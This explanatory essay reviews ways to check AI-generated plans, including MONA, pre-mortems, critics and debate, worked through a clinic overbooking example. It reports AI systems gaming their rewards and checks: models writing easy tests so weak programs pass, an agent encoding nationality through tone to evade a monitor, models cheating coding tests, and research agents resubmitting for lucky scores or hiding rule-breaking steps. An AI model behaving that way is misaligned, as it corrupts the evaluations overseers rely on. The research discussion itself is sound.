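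### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps later outcomes out of the reward. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which one action sets up another and the agent earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. An agent that learns from final results can discover such combinations of actions even if no human understands them.

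Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action aₜ to maximise

r(xₜ, aₜ) + γ r(xₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(xₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …,

where x is again the state of the world and r the reward at each step. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, maximises only

r_I(xₜ, aₜ) + r_A(xₜ, aₜ).

The term r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the consequences. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. It gets no credit when an early action helps later for reasons the overseer did not foresee.

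In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. A second model checked that each test was correct but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received the same scores at each step, but its training gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. It earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Similarly, a planner that helps choose how its own success is measured could, for example, propose counting only empty appointment slots and then recommend overbooking, which fills slots whether or not patients get seen.

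Another experiment shows how using outcomes can bring the problem back. An agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the results. When they based approval of the summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality would have missed.

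The evidence for MONA comes from small, artificial settings. The simplest is a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and collecting the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a reproduction in this setting, reports a cheating rate of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA. Heath took these figures from data that the original team had released and did not repeat the full training, so the reproduction adds less evidence than it may appear to.

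Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for a few thousand steps at most, against about a million in the original work, so they may not have learned enough to cheat. Whether MONA works with a realistic, fallible overseer over long training is still unknown.

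Even when MONA works, it can prevent a system from learning good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. A planner trained this way would similarly be unlikely to learn strategies whose merits its overseer can't see.

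### What each method leaves unsolved

Hindsight simulation reduces the reward for advice that sounds good but turns out badly, while MONA removes the reward for setting up an unforeseen payoff several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent a model from telling users what they want to hear, because a model can do that in a single answer. They add that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well.

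MONA therefore offers little protection when a planner writes one document and then stops. The whole plan is a single step, so its reward is approval on the spot, which is what failed in the shop. Hindsight simulation suits this case better, if someone can build a good enough simulator.

The balance shifts if the planner also runs the overbooking software and reports on its results, because it could then learn to influence the figures that the simulator uses or the managers see. Farquhar and colleagues think that, for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to reward foresight and find other ways to stop single answers from misleading reviewers. They warn that simulating the AI's own future actions gives up most of MONA's benefits, although it still prevents the system from learning to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. No experiment has compared the two methods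 on realistic plans.

### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute take the argument further in discussing the prospect of AI doing much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that training for approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss, because reviewers mark down the errors they see and the model learns to avoid those. A missed error may even raise the score if it makes the work look more convincing.

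Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and that training removes 90% of the obvious errors.

| Per 100 plans | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| After training, subtle errors unchanged | 8 | 20 | 33% | 19 |
| After training, subtle errors doubled | 8 | 40 | 23% | 37 |

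In the middle row, the plans have improved and fewer errors get past the reviewers. But the reviewers may trust their checks too much, because they remember catching 74% of errors and now catch only 33%. The overall result gets worse only if training creates subtle errors as well as leaving existing ones in place. The experiment in which RLHF made people approve more wrong answers suggests that it can, but Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often it does.

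Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. An AI may make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. It may rely on arguments that people can't follow. It can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. But the failures they cite in recent models are ones that people did catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. They say many such errors are still fairly easy to find, so their main concern is a prediction about harder tasks.

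In most fields, later results expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They argue that alignment research can't depend on it, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The clinic chain is in a better position because, if it measures its results properly, it will probably learn within a year that the overbooking plan has failed, after losing $400,000. The argument is therefore strongest for plans whose failure would be irreversible or hard to recognise.

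They see two possible ways to train models for such work, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train a model on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. But someone must be able to judge the harder task to confirm that it has. Developers could instead divide a hard question into easier ones. Some of those will still need difficult judgements, and the answers are hard to combine because they may share a mistaken assumption.

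### Replacing judgement with tests

Chen and colleagues give the best reply so far, using tests chosen in advance to judge which AI-generated ideas work. They asked AI agents to fix ten known failures of language models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The agents proposed training methods, applied them to small models for about 30 minutes at a time and saw the models' scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

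For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also carried over to larger models. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the researchers had no chance to test and revise theirs.

Some agents still tried to exploit the scoring, and Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, deliberately using the optimizer's curse. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or concealed a step that broke the rules. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so a single test would have been a poor substitute for judgement.

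This counters Bowkis and colleagues' argument only for problems that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues themselves contrast their tasks with those that are hard to supervise. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a related reason for optimism: much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating.

It therefore matters how much of a plan can be tested. The clinic chain could give the overbooking software last year's bookings, hide which patients came, and count how many absences it predicts correctly. That would take days, and persuasive writing by the planner wouldn't change the count. But last year's records can't show how patients will react when two of them arrive for the same slot, because the clinics weren't overbooking then.

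## Pre-mortems: assuming the plan has failed and asking why

The clinics' managers can only imagine how patients will react to a double booking, and a pre-mortem gives them a procedure for doing so. They assume that the plan has already failed and explain why, rather than asking what might go wrong.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the method, argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that one reason so many projects fail is that people with doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team to assume the plan has failed and asks them to explain why, so they can point out its weaknesses without seeming disloyal.

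### The procedure

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person silently writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of giving offence.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns to add a different one until the team has recorded them all.
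5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing new algorithms for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. Both facts came from people in the room, and a reviewer who read only the plan would probably have missed them.

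Unlike adversarial critique, a pre-mortem gives the job of finding faults to everyone, including the plan's supporters.

### A pre-mortem on the clinic plan

Suppose that the chain's managers, a doctor and two receptionists meet before anyone signs the contract. The leader announces that a year has passed, the $400,000 is gone and waste is still 17%. Their list includes these five causes:

| Cause of failure | Change to the plan | Early sign of trouble |
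|---|---|---|
| The booking records counted late cancellations as missed visits, so the software learned to predict the wrong thing | Separate the two in the records first | Patients marked as likely absentees keep turning up |
| Six sites had an older booking system, and connecting it took eight months | Make the vendor connect one of those sites before the chain pays | The first connection misses its date |
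| Both patients kept coming on Monday mornings, waits passed an hour and regular patients left | Double-book at most one slot per session | Longer waits on Mondays |
| Receptionists got tired of apologising and stopped double-booking | Let receptionists help set the limits | They override more of the software's suggestions |
| The software mostly double-booked patients from poor areas, and the chain switched it off after complaints | Check whom it selects before the launch | A few areas account for most double bookings |

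The chain could check the first two causes this week, because they concern its existing records and systems. The other three are guesses about how people will behave, and writing them down doesn't show how likely they are.

The changes can also lower the forecast benefit, so a safer version of the plan may no longer be worth buying. If a limit of one double booking per session halves the number of slots the software recovers, waste will fall by 4 percentage points instead of 8. That is worth $450,000 at the planner's valuation, so the chain would need an 89% chance of success to break even on a $400,000 purchase.

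### Experiments with people

Klein's article supports the method with one number, a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for outcomes when they imagine that an event has already happened. But *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the experiment he refers to, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), did not assess the quality of the reasons. It found that people who treated an event as certain came up with about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as possible. The extra reasons are useful only if some of them are true and important.

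Later accounts have repeated the mistake. For example, EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, cites Klein's article to claim an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

In *The premortem*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured 178 university students' confidence in a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students assessed the plan under five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. They reported that the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. That recovery is reasonable if the solutions would work, but nobody carried out the plan, so we don't know whether they would.

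Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran the most informative of the three experiments. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and the changes for creativity and usefulness.

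*The premortem* reports that the pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both measures and proposed more effective changes. The scenario came from a historical case, so the panel could also check whether teams had found the serious problems the original project missed. The pre-mortem teams did better at this too, which is stronger evidence than a high plausibility score. However, 101 people make only about 20 teams, so one unusually knowledgeable engineer could have made a noticeable difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether a pre-mortem works better than other methods, such as a good checklist.

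None of these experiments shows whether real plans do better after a pre-mortem. The closest evidence is from timed field exercises, where teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls when they used a pre-mortem, but we can infer little from a short exercise about a plan that takes a year.

### Pre-mortems on real projects

EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility. Teams identified 1,232 risks, about 32 per session, and each session took about three hours. When projects later drew up formal risk registers, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the pre-mortems, and more detailed reviews added the rest. This comparison favours the pre-mortems because they came first, so any risk that both methods would have found was counted as theirs. EFCOG measured how quickly teams found risks and how serious those risks were, but not whether the projects finished on time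 or within budget.

Finding a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of their main worries was that the games were too complex, for example with too many levels, but few teams simplified their designs. The clinic managers could likewise buy the software for all 20 sites even after predicting that receptionists will stop double-booking.

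### Having a model look for failures in its own plan

Language models can do something similar to a pre-mortem before they act. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and using other tools.

The check relies on a record of past mistakes, which the researchers built by having an agent attempt each practice task three times. When some attempts succeeded and others failed, a model compared them and described the flaw in the failed plan. Another model then merged similar flaws, and the researchers removed the narrow ones. Three remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and checking sources too superficially.

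When the agent writes a plan for a new task, a reviewing step receives the plan, a summary of any work so far, the available tools, and the three errors with examples. It flags any of these errors in the plan and revises the plan, repeating this until the plan passes. If the agent gets stuck later, it writes a new plan, which goes through the same check.

The researchers tested PreFlect on the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. GPT-4.1 solved 76 tasks (46.06%) with the basic agent and 96 (58.18%) with PreFlect, which is 22% fewer failures. When the researchers removed the list of errors and kept everything else, it solved 83 (50.30%). Most of the improvement therefore depended on knowing how earlier plans had failed. Looking ahead without that knowledge accounted for at most seven of the 20 additional tasks, which could be due to chance.

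This makes PreFlect closer to a checklist than to Klein's exercise, in which people must think of the causes themselves. In a later paper, *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) also used past failures. They trained a model on successful and failed runs of the same tasks to warn an agent when its next action was likely to cause trouble. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% on simulated science tasks and from 72.7% to 80.4% on web tasks.

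Before building that system, the same team tested how far ahead a model should forecast. On the web tasks, forecasting up to the next milestone raised success to 74.1%, while forecasting the entire remaining path lowered it to 71.1%. The differences are small, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that errors accumulate in long forecasts. That would be a problem for the overbooking plan, which takes a year.

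### Failures that stay hidden

An agent usually learns quickly that a web page won't load, but a plan can also go wrong without any immediate sign. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure this kind of failure. Models write step-by-step plans for 100 cooking tasks, and the benchmark runs each plan in a simulated kitchen.

Some failures are immediate, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. Others are latent, meaning that every step works but the result is bad. For example, a robot could cut raw chicken, chop salad on the same unwashed board, and serve a salad that may be contaminated.

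To reduce these failures, Lu and colleagues tested a set of instructions they call counterfactual foresight. The model receives the cooking task and, before committing to each action, has to predict how it would change the state of the kitchen, check for hazards or impossible steps, and revise the action if it finds a problem. It writes the complete plan without feedback from the kitchen. They also tested a simpler method in which the model writes a full draft and then corrects it with a checklist.

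| | GPT-5.4: latent failures per plan | GPT-5.4: plans affected | Claude Opus 4.6: latent failures per plan | Claude Opus 4.6: plans affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 1.11 | 56% | 1.06 | 29% |
| Counterfactual foresight | 0.34 | 17% | 0.30 | 20% |
| Draft and checklist | 0.40 | 14% | 0.26 | 16% |

Foresight cut latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was much better than the checklist at preventing immediate failures and about as good at preventing latent ones. Weaker models gained less from either method.

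As with PreFlect, it helped to tell the model what sort of problem to look for. When GPT-5.4 only had to check for safety hazards, latent failures fell to 0.55 per plan. They stayed at 1.13 when it only had to keep track of the state of the kitchen, so imagining the consequences of each action was not enough by itself.

Feedback during execution didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-5.4 was shown the result of every step, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan. Contamination wasn't visible in the kitchen, and the extra actions the model took to fix visible problems created more chances for hidden ones. The clinics could have the same problem if they watched only the number of empty slots while dissatisfied patients gradually left.

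These results are encouraging for plans whose hazards people already understand. The simulator has rules about contamination and ovens left on, and the checklist includes food and appliance safety. Nobody has written equally reliable rules for how patients and receptionists will respond to overbooking.

### Generic causes and unranked lists

If a manager gives a model only the overbooking plan and asks why it failed, the model may answer that staff resisted the change, the data were poor and the vendor was late. These reasons could apply to almost any software purchase. A planner may also overlook the questions its own recommendation depends on.

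One way to test a cause is to ask what the chain would do differently because of it. "Staff resisted" doesn't suggest much, but "Receptionists stopped double-booking because they had to apologise to both patients" suggests asking receptionists what limit they could live with. PreFlect's three errors are general too, but they helped because the system turned them into changes to a particular plan. To get specific causes, the chain could give the model its complaints, staff surveys and notes from earlier software projects. The model would still lack what people know but have never written down, like the developers' shortcut in Klein's case.

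A model can also flag too many plans. PreFlect flagged 74% of the plans it checked, but the basic agent solved 46% of the tasks without any such check, so some of the flagged plans would probably have worked. False alarms matter little when a revision costs a few cents, but more if every warning leads the chain to hire a consultant or delay the purchase.

Even a list of specific causes says little about the chance of failure. Suppose a pre-mortem produces 32 risks, each independent and serious enough to sink the plan. The chance that at least one of them happens is

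P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)³²,

where p is the probability of each risk. If p is 1%, the plan has a 28% chance of failing, and if p is 5%, it has an 81% chance. The same list could therefore describe a fairly safe plan or a very bad one.

EFCOG suggests ranking the risks by giving each person about three sticky notes to put on the ones that worry them most. Some ranking is necessary, since about four in five of the pre-mortem risks at Savannah River were graded moderate or low in its risk registers. But a vote may favour risks that are easy to picture. The chain could instead multiply each risk's probability by the loss it would cause. A 20% chance of a $100,000 connection problem has an expected cost of $20,000, while a 10% chance of losing $600,000 worth of patients has an expected cost of $60,000. The probabilities would be rough guesses, but the managers could see where they disagree.

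A list of reasons for failure also leaves out the cost of rejecting the plan. The planner values the clinics' 18% waste at about $2 million over the forecast period, and much of that loss will continue if they do nothing. Klein has since added variations that address both gaps. His online course, ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, includes one technique for ranking causes of failure and another for weighing the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing.

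### Lower confidence can be less accurate

Pre-mortems seem to lower people's confidence fairly reliably. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to assess a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. Confidence fell more among students who imagined the plan had failed than among those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task.

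Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how good the plans are. A reviewer is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the plans they give a 70% chance actually succeed. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the managers give every plan a 65% chance of success, and a pre-mortem always reduces that to 50%. If 30% of the plans succeed, their Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.25. If 80% succeed, it worsens from 0.18 to 0.25. In both cases, the managers have become more cautious without getting any better at telling good plans from bad ones.

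Lowering the estimated chance of success from 65% to 50% may not change the decision either. The overbooking plan breaks even at 44%, so the managers should buy the software at both estimates.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 37 additions to a basic prompt, including a pre-mortem, made models' forecasts more accurate. Four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events at the end of 2024. Adding a pre-mortem lowered the Brier score by 0.008, a tiny improvement that could easily be chance (adjusted p = 0.77). The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by always answering 50%.

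The pre-mortem prompt didn't make the models more hesitant. Their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the basic prompt. This doesn't directly contradict the human results, because the models were predicting outside events instead of judging a plan, and an answer near 0% can be just as confident as one near 100%. The models are also old, and newer ones may respond differently. But the study gives the clinics no reason to trust a model's success estimate more when it follows a pre-mortem.

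### What a team gains by writing its own list

Klein claims several benefits besides a list of risks. People feel valued when they notice a weakness that others missed, their colleagues learn from them, and the team becomes more alert to early signs of trouble. Those who have invested too much in a project also become less determined to push ahead regardless. If the clinic managers ask a model for a finished list, they may get the risks but few of these benefits. A receptionist who has predicted long Monday queues will probably watch for them more carefully than one who has received a document that mentions them.

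The evidence for these benefits is weak, though. In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no detectable difference in confidence between people who did a pre-mortem alone and people who did it in a group. That suggests the drop in confidence may not require a discussion, although the sample was small and the students working alone still had to think of their own reasons. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with GPT-4's in a qualitative case study, but did not test whether a team that reads a model's list prepares as well as one that writes its own.

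A model also has some advantages. It can read every complaint from all 20 clinics, and it has no boss to offend, although training on people's approval could still make it too gentle about a plan they like. The chain can use both methods by having staff write their own reasons first and then check the model's list for any they missed. If staff read the model's list first, they may stop looking for other reasons, and the chain could lose the kind of local knowledge that rescued the military project.

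## Adversarial critique and debate

A pre-mortem relies on the people who know a plan to find its faults. The clinic chain could also ask a critic to find them, or hold a debate on whether the plan is better than a rival option.

### Four ways to challenge the same plan

This is what the clinic chain would put into each method and what it would get back:

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
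| Self-critique | The planner gets its own overbooking plan and a request to find faults | Its doubts and a revised plan |
| Separate critic | Another model or a consultant gets the plan and the booking records | A list of faults, or a report that there are no serious ones |
| Devil's advocate | A manager or model gets the plan and an order to oppose it | The best case against buying the software, whatever the advocate really thinks |
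| Debate | One model argues for the software, another for text reminders, and the managers judge | Two opposing cases and a verdict |

A separate critic, a devil's advocate and a debate give the managers different kinds of evidence. If a critic that was free to approve the plan objects to it, the fact that it objected is some evidence against the plan. A devil's advocate would have objected to any plan, so only the content of its objections counts. A debate's verdict only ranks the options against each other, so the software could beat the reminders even if neither is worth the money.

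Self-critique requires the fewest resources, but a planner that misunderstood the 18% figure once will probably misunderstand it again. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models that corrected themselves without outside feedback became less accurate, often by changing right answers to wrong ones. The models that improved their own web-search and cooking plans had a list of errors or hazards to look for.

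### Assigned and sincere dissent

Management researchers compared ways to challenge a plan long before language models existed. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also builds a counterplan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two plans. Researchers usually compare both methods with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenges.

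Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice, but the case for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared all three approaches in groups that met in person or through computers. The groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than the others. However, nobody carries out a laboratory group's recommendations, so these results don't show that they would have worked.

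Someone assigned to disagree also seems less useful than someone who really does. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion the group didn't know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three advocates. One of those advocates believed what they were arguing, so the role itself may have made the others take the arguments less seriously. In an earlier study by the same team, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

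*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including someone who preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

If a receptionist at one of the clinics already thinks overbooking will fail, the chain should therefore hear from that receptionist before it assigns anyone to argue against the plan. A model has some advantages when no one sincerely objects. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and suggests that AI agents could take over the role. But a model's objections are also assigned, and staff who know this may dismiss them just as easily.

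*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that intervened only when it seemed useful. In the study, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members, or argue for another candidate if the group was agreeing too quickly. It didn't know which candidate was best.

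Fifteen of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate without the model, compared with 52 of 92 (57%) with it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocate messages, because nearly all participants also received summaries. The model also made groups more likely to agree unanimously, which helped them under this scoring. The result is still encouraging for the clinics, where the doctor, the receptionists and the accountant each know something different about missed visits. Unlike in the experiment, though, combining what they know won't produce a certain answer.

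### Debates about questions with known answers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. A manager who reads a persuasive plan from a single planner is in much the same position as a judge listening to that adviser.

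In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges were people without expertise in the subject or AI models that were mostly weaker than the debaters. About half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. These are the shares of correct judgements before and after hearing the arguments:

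| Judge | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.9% → 90.4% | not tested |

Debate helped people in both studies, while a single adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views, but too small among sceptics to rule out chance. When a single adviser argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person ended up wrong about half the time.

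The judges were still far from reliable after a debate. In the COVID-19 study, their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after a debate, compared with 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser and 0.25 for always answering 50%. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though possibly by chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were still more accurate than the human judges, probably because they had seen many of the facts in training. They would therefore have had little to learn from debate, and the debater arguing the false side could talk them out of correct answers.

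In both studies, the answer already existed when the debate began, and the debaters could point to facts that supported it. Debaters could do the same when arguing about what the clinics' booking records show. But no facts yet establish how many patients will leave next year because of longer waits, so debaters can only give the managers reasons on each side, and the more persuasive side may be wrong. Carro and colleagues also warn that their questions were simple and that the results may not generalise to harder tasks.

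### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a form of debate that is closer to plan review. One model proposes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers could check every answer automatically, but the judge had no access to that check.

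The experiments used five pairs of stronger and weaker models and measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic to the proposer raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two.

The pairs that benefited differed from the others in having a critic that recognised wrong answers better than the judge did alone, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

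Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected nearly the same share of right ones as before. If a critic could do the same for plans, reducing the pass rate for bad ones from 60% to 50%, a plan that passed would have a 43.5% chance of being good instead of 39%, which is still just below the clinics' break-even point.

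The critic's first statement accounted for almost all of the improvement, and further argument added nothing measurable, so one good critique may be a better use of money than a long debate. Elasky and colleagues hope the method will work for long-term planning, but they didn't test it there. The clinics also couldn't easily confirm that a critic was better than their managers at spotting bad plans, because they would need past plans with known outcomes, such as their earlier software purchases, and a critic that hadn't already seen the results.

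If the chain holds a debate between overbooking and reminders, it should also make sure that an option doesn't win just because its advocate is more persuasive. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI judges in legal disputes, distinguishes advocates who raise a new point from those who make the same point more convincingly. Only a new point gives the judge more information. The chain could have the two models swap sides and argue again. If the managers choose whichever option the stronger model defends, their choice reflects the models' skill at arguing more than the merits of the options.

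### Missed, invented and trivial faults

Critics often miss serious problems. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews by five AI systems. The human reviewers found 31% of the critical flaws, while two of the AI systems, DeepReview and CycleReviewer, found 35% and 22%. These figures are probably too high, because the list of flaws came from the reviews themselves and left out any that everybody missed.

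The AI systems in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did poorly at finding contradictions that researchers had planted in papers, although about a third of the planted passages didn't fit the surrounding text and should have stood out. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models were poor at finding flaws when reviewing a whole paper but did better when told to look for errors. So the clinics would probably learn more by asking a critic to check how the planner calculated the 18% than by asking for a general assessment of the plan.

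Critics also invent faults. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers of computer chip designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking for reasons before the verdict improved the results more than any other change. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists typical objections to correct programs, including warnings about crashes that would never happen and complaints about speed when speed was not a requirement.

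An invented fault can ruin good work if the planner believes it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem, then changed its answer to 7 after a reviewer objected, citing a theorem that didn't apply. A weaker reviewer in the same study made the opposite mistake, often restating the solution in polished language and declaring it correct.

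Other objections are true but don't matter. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system in which several models debate the weaknesses of a scientific paper. The developers examined 100 of its objections that didn't match any on a reference list. Only 13 were wrong, 20 repeated limitations that the paper had already admitted, and the other 67 were at least plausible. A manager given 67 plausible objections would still have to work out which of them could change the decision.

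One way to do this is to estimate how much each objection, if correct, would reduce the plan's benefit. At the planner's valuation, the overbooking software pays for itself if it cuts waste by about 3.6 percentage points, and the projected cut is 8 points. An objection that would lower that figure by only half a point isn't enough by itself to make the software lose money. If the software can't connect to six of the 20 clinics, the benefit could fall by much more.

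### A critic can be worse than none

Du and colleagues tested whether using a critic can make the final result worse than having none. Their system could try eight of 96 ways to build a prediction model. After each attempt, an AI critic reviewed the scores so far and recommended what to try next. In the comparison group, the system chose at random. In both groups, the system kept the best design it had found.

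With a small 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the worst case, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The critic had found a strong design in the first round and praised it in every later round, but kept recommending worse alternatives.

Random mistakes did little harm, because a bad design cost one attempt and the system kept its best result. Consistent mistakes were more expensive because they kept steering the search away from the good designs. Du and colleagues describe this with a simplified model. In each round, the critic has a probability q of choosing the best of m random options and a probability β of wasting the attempt. Otherwise, it chooses at random. On average, each round is then worth

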